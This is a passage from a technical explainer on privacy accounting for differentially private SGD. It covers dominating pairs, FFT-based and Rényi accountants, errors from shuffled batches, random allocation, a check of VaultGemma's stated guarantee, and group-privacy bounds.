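The exact formula for δ(ε) depends only on the distribution of the total loss. If the losses of two steps are independent, we can find the chance that they total t by taking each pair of losses that adds up to t, multiplying their chances, and adding the products. This operation, called convolution, also gives the distribution of the total of two dice. Convolving T copies of the one-step distribution gives the distribution of the total loss after T steps.

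Training steps are not independent. A record's gradient at step 500 depends on the current parameters, which depend on the noise added at every earlier step. An attacker may also have designed the record so that its influence changes over the run. The calculation therefore needs to replace the true output distributions with ones that do not depend on earlier steps and under which the record's effect is at least as large.

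Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, supplied the theory for this. The privacy profile of a mechanism is the smallest valid δ for every value of ε. A dominating pair is a pair of distributions whose own profile is at least as high as the mechanism's at every ε, negative values included. Zhu and colleagues proved two facts that make such pairs useful:

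- Every mechanism has a dominating pair that is exactly tight, even if no single pair of datasets is the worst case for all ε. The two distributions can always be one-dimensional.
- If a pair dominates one step, T independent draws from the pair dominate T steps, even when each step depends on the outputs of the earlier ones.

For the sampled Gaussian mechanism, P and Q form such a pair. The order matters because P against Q covers removing a record from the larger dataset, and Q against P covers adding it. Datasets that differ in several records need a different pair.

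Computing the total correctly requires negative values of ε, even though nobody reports them. They describe how often a step produces evidence against the record's presence, which can offset evidence from a later step.

The composed guarantee treats every noisy gradient as published. It therefore holds even for someone who saw all the intermediate models.

### Making the convolution computable

The privacy loss in DP-SGD is continuous, so a program has to approximate its distribution by probabilities on a grid. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019), by Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, applies the fast Fourier transform to these probabilities, so that two distributions can be convolved by multiplying corresponding entries. For T identical steps, the program transforms the one-step distribution once, raises every entry to the power T, and transforms back. *Computing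 Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021), by Koskela and Honkela, covers steps that differ from one another.

Small errors in each step can add up to a large one over thousands of steps. Gopi and colleagues reduced the total error by rounding each loss to the nearest grid point and then shifting the whole grid slightly, so that the approximate distribution has the same mean as the original. The rounding errors of different steps then average zero and mostly cancel. With k steps and grid spacing h, the total error in ε is of order h√k instead of hk.

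Their theorem gives the grid spacing needed for a chosen accuracy. For the running example, a spacing of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ guarantees that ε is correct to within 0.001 and δ to within 10⁻⁸. The grid has roughly 800,000 points, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. For k identical steps, the running time grows roughly as √k, compared with k^1.5 for the earlier method. In their experiments, the earlier program became unstable beyond 2,000 steps.

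The theorem ignores rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic, so Gopi and colleagues' program accepts only values of δ above 10⁻¹⁰. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is just above this limit.

One can also choose an approximation that never understates δ. An older method called Privacy Buckets does this by rounding every loss up to the next grid point, which biases the result upward. With the spacing above, the average error of half a grid step would add about 0.009 to the total loss over 3,125 steps, or about 5% of the true ε. Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues (2022), in *Connect the Dots*, found the lowest possible overestimate of δ on a given grid. They plot the smallest valid δ against e^ε, which always gives a convex curve, and join its values at the grid points with straight lines. These lines never fall below the curve, so they never understate δ, and they form the profile of a pair of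 distributions whose losses lie on the grid. The paper also gives a method that understates δ, so the true value lies between the two results, but it proves that there is no best underestimate.

Researchers have continued to work on speed. *Faster Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization* (2022) presents an algorithm that changes the grid as the composition proceeds. Zhu and colleagues avoid choosing a grid in advance by storing a formula for the Fourier transform of the loss and integrating it numerically. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) also describes the saddle-point accountant, which reweights the distribution of the loss so that its centre moves towards the rare outcomes that determine δ, then approximates the result by a Gaussian.

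For the running example, tracking the full distribution gives an ε of 0.158 for removing a record and 0.155 for adding one. The guarantee has to cover both cases, so ε is the larger value, 0.158.

### When the whole run looks like one Gaussian comparison

The total loss is the sum of thousands of small independent pieces, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is close to a Gaussian. Its variance when q is small is about

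μ² = T · q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1),

and its mean is about half that. These are exactly the mean and variance of the loss in a much simpler problem: deciding from one number whether it came from N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1). The whole training run is then about as revealing as a single noisy observation in which the record shifts the centre by μ standard deviations. For large σ, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the shift is close to

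μ ≈ q√T/σ.

In the running example, q√T/σ is 0.048, and the longer formula gives 0.049. Two Gaussians with shift μ have a Rényi divergence of αμ²/2 at order α. At order 2 this is μ² = 0.0024, which matches the total in the first row of the Rényi table.

With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the corresponding profile is

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 0.157 for μ = 0.049 and ε = 0.152 for μ = 0.048, both slightly too small.

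| Method, for the running example at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε | Proven upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ε values | 25.4 | yes |
| Advanced composition | 2.6 | yes |
| Rényi divergence, Markov conversion | 0.240 | yes |
| Rényi divergence, sharper conversion | 0.176 | yes |
| Full distribution of the loss | 0.158 | yes, with its error bound |
| Gaussian approximation, exact variance | 0.157 | no |
| Gaussian approximation, μ = q√T/σ | 0.152 | no |

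The Gaussian approximation underestimates the risk because the privacy loss of a single step has no upper limit but cannot fall below ln(1 − q). This makes the upper tail of the total loss heavier than a Gaussian's, and a small δ is determined by that tail. With σ = 3 and thousands of steps, the error is about 1%.

The Gaussian approximation's error is much larger with less noise. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) reports an ε of 0.80 for 10,000 steps with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For the same settings, the Gaussian approximation gives 0.70 and the shortcut μ = q√T/σ gives 0.43. In similar experiments, Gopi and colleagues found that the Gaussian method significantly understated ε and the Rényi accountant overstated it. The approximation is good for understanding how the settings affect privacy,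 but it should not be used to state a guarantee because it can understate ε.

### Profiles and trade-off functions

Differential privacy also limits every test of whether the record was in the dataset. Such a test can wrongly answer "yes" when the record was absent (a false alarm) or "no" when it was present (a miss). The trade-off function f gives the lowest miss rate that any test can reach at each false-alarm rate a. A test that ignores the outputs and answers "yes" with probability a has a miss rate of 1 − a, so privacy is better the closer f is to 1 − a.

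The trade-off function and the privacy profile carry the same information. Take any test with false-alarm rate a. The event "the test answers yes" has probability a without the record, so with the record its probability is at most e^ε · a + δ(ε), for every ε at once. The miss rate is therefore at least 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε · a, and the best bound comes from the most favourable ε:

f(a) = max over ε of [1 − δ(ε) − e^ε · a].

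The reverse conversion has the same form:

δ(ε) = max over a of [1 − f(a) − e^ε · a].

Each pair (ε, δ(ε)) defines a straight line that touches f from below, and f is the maximum of these lines over all ε, including negative values. Dong, Roth and Su proved this equivalence for relations in which the two datasets can be swapped. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* extends it to one-directional relations, such as additions only, so an analyst can treat additions and removals separately and often prove stronger guarantees.

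Even for a single event, the full trade-off curve can give a tighter bound than one published (ε, δ) pair. If an event has a 3% chance without the record, as before, then ε = 0.158 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limit its chance with the record to at most 3.52%. The Gaussian trade-off function, f(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ), lowers that limit to about 3.35%. The (ε, δ) pair that gives this tighter limit has an ε of about 0.091 and a δ of about 0.0006, which is too large a δ to publish as a privacy guarantee for 50,000 people.

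### What a Rényi accountant cannot recover

A Rényi accountant also gives a curve, with one value per order, but no conversion can recover the exact guarantee from that curve, even for a single Gaussian comparison. Zhu and colleagues compare Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to randomized response, which outputs one bit that is correct with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. Randomized response satisfies the same Rényi bound, α/2 at every order α. At δ = 0.3, the Gaussian mechanism has an ε of 0.277, but randomized response has an ε of 0.471. A conversion that uses only the Rényi bound must be valid for both, so it cannot give an ε below 0.471.

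A Rényi bound at one order rules out certain combinations of false-alarm rate and miss rate. One rule combines the bounds for all orders from 0.5 upwards by taking, at each false-alarm rate, the highest miss rate that any of them enforces. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that no other rule could get a stronger guarantee from the Rényi bounds alone, and Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*. For each point on the resulting curve, they construct a mechanism with only two possible outputs that reaches the point and satisfies every Rényi bound, so any stronger claim would be false for that mechanism. The best curve requires orders between 0.5 and 1, which ordinary Rényi accountants leave out.

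Applied to the running example, the same construction gives a mechanism that outputs "yes" with probability 0.077% if the record is present and 0.064% if it is absent. Its Rényi divergences are no larger than the training run's at any order, yet its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 0.176. The sharper conversion therefore already gives the lowest ε that the Rényi costs alone can guarantee for this run. Lowering it from 0.176 to 0.158 requires more information about the mechanism.

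Rényi accounting is still useful. Riess and colleagues note that some methods that track a separate privacy budget for each individual, and some analyses of hyperparameter tuning, rely on it entirely.

### Pitfalls when the batches are sampled

A numerical accountant's bound is only as good as the pair of distributions it is given. Lebeda and colleagues examined an easy mistake in choosing that pair. For a single sampled step, removing a record is at least as revealing as adding one for every ε ≥ 0. Some accountants were built on the assumption that removal is therefore also the worst case for the whole run, so they composed only that direction.

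The counterexample uses a mechanism that outputs one bit. If the dataset contains only zeros, the bit is 0 with probability 3/4. If the batch includes a record with value 1, the bit is 1 with probability 3/4. The sampling rate is 1/2, so adding this record to the all-zero dataset makes the two outputs equally likely. The table gives the smallest valid δ.

| | e^ε = 4/3 | e^ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, removal | 0.167 | 0 |
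| One step, addition | 0.083 | 0 |
| Two steps, removal | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Two steps, addition | 0.229 | 0.063 |

After two steps, whether adding or removing a record is worse depends on ε. An accountant that checked only removal would report a δ of 0.167 when the true value is 0.229. This happens because addition is worse at negative ε even for one step, and composition carries that difference over to positive ε.

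To avoid this problem, Google's privacy library composes the two directions, adding and removing a record, separately and takes the larger δ. This precaution may be unnecessary for Gaussian noise. Lebeda and colleagues searched a wide range of settings and found no case in which addition gave the larger δ, and they conjecture that none exists. The Markov conversion does not have this problem, because removal has the larger Rényi divergence at every order above 1 and still does when the divergences are summed over steps.

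A second mistake is to use an accountant for independent sampling when the program draws batches of a fixed size. In a fixed-size batch, an added record pushes another one out, so the sum can move by twice the clipping length. Lebeda and colleagues show that the same guarantee then needs exactly twice the noise. They also found that, if the noise stays the same, ε can grow by far more than a factor of two. For the run with σ = 0.8 above, ε rises from 0.80 with independent sampling to 12.98 with fixed-size batches. The noise that a run needs falls roughly in proportion to the sampling rate only down to a certain level, a little under σ = 1 for independent sampling and a little under σ = 2 for fixed-size batches. Below that level ε rises very steeply, and σ = 0.8 is close to the level for independent sampling but far below the one for fixed-size batches. Batches made by shuffling the dataset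 need their own analysis.

Fixed-size batches are even harder to analyse when neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. A replaced record can push the sum one way at one step and the other way at the next, and for Laplace noise Lebeda and colleagues found that the worst combination of directions depends on ε. For Gaussian noise they built a numerical accountant from a pair of distributions guaranteed to be at least as bad as the worst case, but it did not generally beat the Rényi accountant. Tracking the full distribution of the privacy loss gives the exact answer only if the dominating pair is tight for the whole run, and nobody has proved which pair is tight in this setting.

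## Does the accounting describe the training that is actually run?

The ε of 0.158 for the running example is correct only if the training program meets certain conditions:

- It draws each record independently at each step, with probability q, and keeps the draws secret.
- A record affects only its own term in the sum of clipped gradients.
- The noise has the stated size, whatever the data.
- Nobody used the private records to choose the training settings.

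Anyone reading the guarantee also needs to know what counts as a record, and whether neighbouring datasets differ by an addition or a replacement.

Training programs often break the first condition. Most software shuffles the dataset, cuts it into equal-sized batches, works through them once and then starts another pass. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016 and assumed independent draws only "for ease of analysis". *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient. Their users usually report the ε calculated for independent sampling, called Poisson sampling.

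### Why shuffled batches leak more

Suppose a program shuffles a dataset of four records and splits it into two batches of two. Three of the records each contribute −1 to their batch's sum. The fourth, x, contributes +1, or 0 if a blank replaces it. The batch without x or its blank always sums to −2, while the other sums to 0 if x is present and −1 if it is not. Before noise is added, an observer can therefore tell which batch has x or its blank, so the random order hides nothing.

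When records are drawn independently, knowing which other records are in a batch doesn't reveal whether x is in it. The reduction to one dimension relied on this, so it fails for shuffling, where knowing the other members of a full batch determines whether x is in it.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger version of this dataset to prove lower bounds on the ε of shuffled training. For one pass of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection here. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for independent sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

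Shuffling is always at least as private as a fixed order, and it is sometimes more private than independent sampling. Chua and colleagues prove that for large enough ε, even a fixed order has a smaller δ than independent sampling. Independent sampling can draw the same record several times in one pass, which makes very revealing outcomes possible.

These two facts give a range for ε in the running example. Eight passes in a fixed order reveal as much as one Gaussian comparison with a shift of √8/3, or 0.94, which gives ε = 4.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Shuffling cannot raise ε above that. A Gaussian approximation for the dataset of −1s gives a lower bound of about 0.2. If this dataset is the worst case, as Chua and colleagues conjecture, the true value is close to 0.2 and the error in reporting 0.158 is modest. The noise mostly hides which batch contains x when σ = 3, but not when σ = 0.5.

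### Audits of shuffled training

An audit runs a mechanism many times with and without a chosen record, measures how well an attacker can tell the two cases apart, and converts the error rates into a lower bound on ε. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) took 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private training, one on image classifiers and one on language models, and found a substantial gap in about two-thirds of them. The table gives the largest gap they found on each of four datasets, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

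| Dataset | σ | Steps per pass | Passes | ε for independent sampling | ε with shuffling, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These audits used a simplified mechanism that only publishes noisy batch sums, and the attacker chose every record's gradient. Annamalai and colleagues also trained real networks. For a small image classifier with batches of 100 and a claimed ε of 1, their audit showed that ε was at least 3.46 when the attacker could insert the target's gradient and one other gradient per batch. With batches of 1,000, the same attack gave a lower bound of only 0.96. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, and all other gradients came from ordinary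 images, the lower bound never exceeded the claimed ε.

The reported guarantee is therefore false for many shuffled runs, although nobody has shown that these runs leak more than claimed when the data is ordinary. But the guarantee has to hold for all data, including data that an attacker helped write.

### Making independent sampling practical

Independent sampling needs fast access to arbitrary records, which is hard when the dataset does not fit in memory. It also produces batches of varying size, which force some systems to recompile the program. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) addressed the first problem by preparing the batches in advance on many machines. They addressed the second by bringing every batch to a fixed size B, adding dummy records of zero weight to smaller batches and discarding randomly chosen records from larger ones.

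Padding is harmless because the dummies add nothing to the sum. Discarding records needs a correction, since an extra record can push another one out of the batch. The correction adds at most

T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a batch exceeds B]

to δ. In the running example, where the expected batch is 128, a maximum of 200 would add about 10⁻⁵ and so double δ. A maximum of 256 would add less than 10⁻¹⁸. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, proves a less wasteful bound for one version of the scheme, which allows a smaller maximum and less padding.

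Chua and colleagues then compared the methods on 46 million records of advertising clicks. With equal noise, private models trained on shuffled and on independently sampled batches were about equally accurate. But shuffling needs more noise to reach ε = 5 when the accounting matches the training, and the added noise made the shuffled models less accurate than the others. This comparison favours shuffling, because Chua and colleagues could compute only a lower bound on the noise it needs. In tests with other values of ε, shuffling did slightly better when ε was large.

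Independent sampling leaves out about 37% of the records in a single pass, and in training without privacy it gave less accurate models than shuffling.

### Random allocation

Random allocation, a newer method, uses each record a fixed number of times without the leak that shuffling causes. It assigns each record to k of t steps, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all other records. With k = 1, a pass of t steps uses every record exactly once, as in shuffling. But the batch sizes vary, so the other records give no information about which step uses x.

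The analysis again comes down to a single record. Without x, a pass produces t independent draws from N(0, σ²). With x, one of the t draws, at a random position, comes from N(1, σ²) instead. The density ratio for the whole pass is the average of the ratios at the individual steps,

(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_t)/t, where wᵢ = e^((2zᵢ − 1)/(2σ²)).

Without the record, each wᵢ has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the average has variance (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/t. Independent sampling at rate 1/t gives the same variance over t steps, to leading order. Random allocation should therefore be about as private as independent sampling when the noise is large. In the running example, its ε is also about 0.16.

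Early work estimated the ε of random allocation by simulation, which is too slow for small δ and gives no formal guarantee. *Privacy Amplification by Random Allocation* (Shenfeld and Feldman) then proved that random allocation is at least as private as independent sampling with a slightly higher sampling rate. The best bounds at the time were typically within 20% of the ε for independent sampling.

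*Efficient privacy loss accounting for subsampling and random allocation* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) closed most of the remaining gap by computing the full distribution of the privacy loss. The accountants in the previous section add up privacy losses, which are logarithms of density ratios, whereas random allocation requires adding the ratios themselves. The ratios vary over such a wide range that an evenly spaced grid would need too many points, so the algorithm uses a grid in which each point is a constant multiple of the one before. It combines steps by doubling, first two, then four, then eight. For k greater than 1, it relies on a proof that random allocation is at least as private as k successive runs in which each record takes part in one of ⌊t/k⌋ steps.

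In the paper's main numerical comparison, the resulting ε never exceeded the value for independent sampling, but neither method is more private in every setting. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026), by other researchers, found that the new bounds almost exactly match the simulations.

High-accuracy calculations were still slow, and some took more than an hour. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, October 2026) divides the range of ratios into bands, each twice as wide as the one below, and uses an evenly spaced grid within each band, which makes the fast Fourier transform usable again. For one scheme that reduces communication between machines, the new program took 0.012 seconds and lowered the proven ε from 0.985 to 0.92 with the same noise.

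Random allocation looks like the best replacement for shuffling. According to Feldman and Shenfeld, earlier experiments found that it gives essentially the same model accuracy as shuffling and noticeably better accuracy than independent sampling. It still needs padding because the batch sizes vary.

### Adding, removing or replacing a record

Shuffling fixes the number of records, so the add-or-remove definition of neighbouring datasets does not fit shuffled training. The comparisons above instead replace the record with a blank one whose gradient is always zero. For independent sampling, this "zero-out" relation gives the same ε as adding or removing a record.

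Replacing one real record with another counts as a removal followed by an addition, and applying the definition twice gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] + δ) + δ.

A guarantee of (ε, δ) for additions and removals therefore becomes (2ε, δ(1 + e^ε)) for replacements. For the running example, this is an ε of 0.316 with a δ of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. An accountant can also compute the guarantee for replacements directly. Lebeda and colleagues proved that under independent sampling, the worst case is replacing a record that contributes +1 with one that contributes −1, when every other record contributes 0. A Gaussian approximation for that pair gives an ε of about 0.32 at the original δ of 10⁻⁵.

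A poisoning attacker who adds a new image is limited by an ε of 0.158, but changing the label of an existing image counts as a replacement, for which the ε is about twice as large. Two papers that both report ε = 1 may therefore describe quite different levels of protection if only one of them defines ε for replacement.

### Layers, tuning and software errors

Some network designs break the second condition. Batch normalization, a common layer in image networks, rescales each record's internal values by the mean and variance over the whole batch, so every record's gradient depends on all the others. Adding x to a batch of 127 could change each of the other clipped gradients by up to 2C. The sum could then move by up to 255C instead of C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 3C. The layer also stores running averages of the data in the finished model without adding noise. A standard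 ResNet18 contains such layers, so private training has to freeze them or use a form of normalization that works within one record. Loss functions that compare the records in a batch also make each record's gradient depend on the others.

Tuning breaks the last condition. If someone trains ten versions of the running example with different learning rates and publishes the best, the choice depends on the private data, and the ε of the winning run does not account for that choice. One safe bound treats all ten models as published. The shift μ then grows by a factor of √10, from 0.049 to 0.155, and ε rises from 0.158 to about 0.55. This bound assumes that the test images used to pick the winner are not private. Tuning on public data avoids the increase in ε.

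Software errors can do more damage than either. If a program clips the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, one record can move the average by up to 2C. In the running example, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of 0.023C, so the record could shift it by 85 standard deviations. It is also easy to add too little noise when a program splits a large batch into 64 parts and adds noise to each. Because variances add, each part needs noise with one-eighth of the total standard deviation. If the programmer divides by 64 instead, the total noise has one-eighth of the intended standard deviation.

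Shuffling code has bugs too. Some data loaders shuffle only within a small buffer, and some programs form batches first and then shuffle the order of the batches. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code for non-private training and found 290 files that batch before shuffling and about 10,800 that shuffle first. When they audited training with a claimed ε of 0.1, they measured an ε of at least 0.29 with a buffer holding a tenth of the data and at least 1.00 with batches formed before shuffling.

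Audits can catch such errors, but they can require training thousands of models. For one image network, 1,000 models were enough to show that the program had not used independent sampling, because the attacker's error rates crossed the full trade-off curve. Showing that the claimed ε of 1 was false took 10,000 models.

### VaultGemma as a test case

In October 2025, Google described *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its noise multiplier of 0.61 is in the range where shuffling can lose most of its protection. Google instead used independent sampling with a maximum batch size, and accounted for this sampling with its own library under the zero-out relation.

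The hardware details allow a rough check of the maximum batch size. Each step ran on 2,048 chips, each processing four sequences at a time over 64 rounds, so a batch could hold at most 524,288 sequences. The expected batch was 517,989 sequences with a standard deviation of about 720, so a batch would overflow only if it were nearly nine standard deviations above average. Over 100,000 steps, the correction for discarded records comes to roughly 10⁻¹², less than 1% of the stated δ. Padding takes up about 1.2% of the capacity, consistent with the team's figure of under 2%.

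The network also meets the second condition, because its normalization layers work within a single sequence. The accounting therefore matches the run's training step.

The choice of record is a more serious limitation. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but the program packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. A document of 3,000 tokens that appears seven times contributes to at least 21 records, so ε = 2 bounds neither its author's privacy loss nor the influence of someone who planted it.

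For replacing one sequence with another, the guarantee becomes ε = 4 with a δ of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If δ is ignored, an observer who starts with even odds could become up to 98% confident about which dataset was used, compared with 88% at ε = 2.

The stated δ is also fairly large for a dataset of this size. The 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly more than one over the number of records, and Abadi and colleagues wanted it to be less than that. This is less worrying for DP-SGD than for a mechanism that occasionally publishes a whole record, because DP-SGD also satisfies the definition at smaller values of δ with a larger ε. In an example from Lebeda and colleagues with σ = 0.8, lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ raises ε from 0.80 to 1.19.

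The guarantee does not cover some choices made before the final training run. The tokenizer came from earlier Gemma models and was not trained with differential privacy. To choose the training settings, the team ran many smaller experiments, including seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level. It does not report the privacy loss from these experiments, so if they used the same text as the final run, the ε of 2 does not account for how that text influenced the final settings.

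## What happens to the guarantee when several records change at once?

The ε of 0.158 for the running example limits the effect of one image. An attacker who can plant one image can usually plant more, and one author's text may fill many records, as with the VaultGemma document that spans 21. Group privacy is the guarantee for datasets that differ in up to r records. We can derive it from the one-record guarantee alone, or we can repeat the analysis of a noisy step with r records in place of one, which takes more work but usually gives a better bound.

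### Adding the records one at a time

Suppose D′ contains r records that D does not. Adding them one by one gives a chain of datasets D₀ = D, D₁, …, D_r = D′, in which each dataset is a neighbour of the next. For any event S, the one-record guarantee gives

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ.

The same guarantee bounds the probability on the right in terms of D₂, and so on to the end of the chain:

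Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(rε) · Pr[M(D_r) ∈ S] + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((r−1)ε)).

The group's ε is therefore rε. Its δ is the single-record δ multiplied by (e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). This factor grows exponentially once rε passes 1, because each link multiplies the δ of every later link by e^ε. The previous section's rule for replacing one record is the case r = 2.

For eight images in the running example, the chain turns ε = 0.158 and δ = 10⁻⁵ into ε = 1.26 and δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The new δ is more than seven times 1/N. For VaultGemma's 21-record document, the chain gives ε = 42 and a δ of about 30 million. Any mechanism satisfies the definition when δ is above 1, so the published pair gives no guarantee for a document of that kind.

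Starting from a different point on the one-record curve gives a better guarantee for the group. To get a δ of 10⁻⁵ for eight images, we can start from a one-record ε of about 0.19 and δ of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a group ε of about 1.5. This is within 1% of the exact value for eight images in the Gaussian approximation. The chain is less accurate for larger groups. For 32 images, it gives an ε of 8.2, while the exact value in the same approximation is 7.5.

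The chain gives a loose bound because it assumes the worst case at every link, which no real sequence of datasets can satisfy. A single added record is easiest to detect when every other record has a zero gradient. But at the next link, the record just added is one of those other records, and if its gradient were zero, adding it would have had no effect. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) criticizes such conversions in general because they can combine bounds that are each correct but that no single pair of datasets attains together.

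Without sampling, this problem goes away if the chain uses the whole trade-off function. When one record shifts a Gaussian by μ standard deviations, r records shift it by at most rμ, and they reach that limit when they all push the same way. The running example is close to this case. Over the whole run, one image has the effect of a shift of about 0.049 standard deviations, and eight images have the effect of a shift of about 0.39.

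### The same chain in Rényi divergence

Rényi divergences do not simply add up along a chain. Let P and Q be the output distributions at the two ends and R the distribution for a dataset between them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

D_(α/2)(P‖Q) ≤ (α − 1)/(α − 2) · D_α(P‖R) + D_(α−1)(R‖Q).

Both divergences on the right have a higher order than the one on the left, so a bound for two records at some order needs a bound for one record at twice that order. If the divergence for one record is at most ρ at order α, and α is at least 4, then the first coefficient is at most 3/2 and the divergence for two records is at most 2.5ρ at order α/2. Mironov rounds this up to 3ρ and repeats the argument c times. The divergence for a group of 2^c records is therefore at most 3^c · ρ at order α/2^c, if α is at least 2^(c+1). Other group sizes must be rounded up to the next power of two.

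To bound the effect of eight images at order 2, we have to start from the bound for one image at order 16, which is 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ per step. Multiplying this by 27 gives a bound of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per step for the eight images.

The factor of 3 in Mironov's rule is larger than necessary for the plain Gaussian mechanism, which has no sampling. There, changing r records gives a Rényi divergence of at most r²α/(2σ²) at order α, and changing one record gives at most rα/(2σ²) at order rα. The first bound is r times the second, but Mironov's rule multiplies the second by 3^(log₂ r), or about r^1.58. The result is too large by a factor of 1.5 for each doubling of r, or about r^0.58 in total.

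Most of this waste comes from the rounding. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, use the inequality with its original coefficients as their baseline. When one record's cost is proportional to the order, as it nearly is for the sampled Gaussian mechanism at moderate orders, we can follow those coefficients through all the doublings. The group then costs r² times as much as one record at the same order, multiplied by

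1 + (1 − 1/r²)/(3α(α − 1)).

The excess is at most one-sixth at order 2 and less than 1% at order 8. For eight images at order 2, the bound falls from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The higher starting order is a harder problem. In the running example, the privacy loss for one record jumps at about order 107, where sampling stops helping. A bound for 64 images at order 2 has to start from the one-record bound at order 128, which is past the jump.

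### Counting how many of the group are in a batch

The alternative is to return to a single noisy step. Suppose an attacker adds r records, and fix the batch of other records, as in the one-record proof. The number k of added records in the batch is binomial, because each enters independently with probability q. Each can move the sum by at most one unit of C, so k of them can move it by k units, a growth in sensitivity that a 2023 theorem by Liu and co-workers left out. The comparison is now between

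- without the group, N(0, σ²)
- with the group, Σ C(r, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(r−k) · N(k, σ²), summed over k = 0, 1, …, r.

For r = 1 this is the worst-case pair from before.

Reducing the problem to one dimension is harder than it was for one record, whose gradient could be rotated onto an axis. Several gradients may point in different directions, and then no rotation lines them all up. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) developed tools for analyzing Gaussian noise around a random shift and suggested using them for groups in DP-SGD. Suppose the length of a random vector shift is never more likely than some random number to exceed any given value. Then shifting the noise along a line by that number is at least as revealing as shifting it by the vector. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, used this to prove that the binomial mixture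 gives a valid bound for every possible set of gradients. The bound extends to the whole run because the same pair of distributions works at each step, whatever the earlier steps produced.

Order 2 shows how the cost depends on r. The Rényi divergence at this order involves the square of the mixture, which amounts to drawing the group twice, independently. If j members appear in the first draw and k in the second, that pair contributes e^(jk/σ²). Averaging over j gives a cost per step of

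ln E[(1 − q + q · e^(k/σ²))^r], with k binomial(r, q).

For eight images in the running example this is 4.94 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of what Mironov's rule gives.

A pair of draws contributes more than 1 only if both contain at least one member of the group. When rq is small, this happens with probability about (rq)², and each draw then usually contains exactly one member. The Rényi divergence is therefore close to r²q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), which is r² times the divergence for one record. The factor r² is consistent with the shift growing linearly in r, because Rényi divergence is proportional to the square of the shift.

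| Images r | Binomial mixture, order 2 | r² × cost of one image | Mironov's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.70 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.70 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.70 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 4.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 32 | 7.96 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 64 | 3.22 × 10⁻³ | 3.15 × 10⁻³ | about 800 |
| 110 | about 32 | 9.32 × 10⁻³ | about 18,000 |

Up to 64 images, the Rényi divergence grows only slightly faster than r², as batches with two or more members of the group become more common. It then rises by several orders of magnitude because of the last term in the average, q^(2r) · e^(r²/σ²), which covers the case in which both draws contain the entire group. This almost never happens, but the exponential outweighs its low probability once r passes 2σ² ln(1/q), or about 107, the same number that limited the order for one record. In general, the jump comes when (α − 1)r reaches that number, so for eight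 images only orders up to about 14 are useful.

This jump occurs because order 2 is too high for a group of 110 images, not because that many images suddenly reveal everything. Tracking the full distribution of the privacy loss avoids having to choose an order.

### When some records are added and others removed

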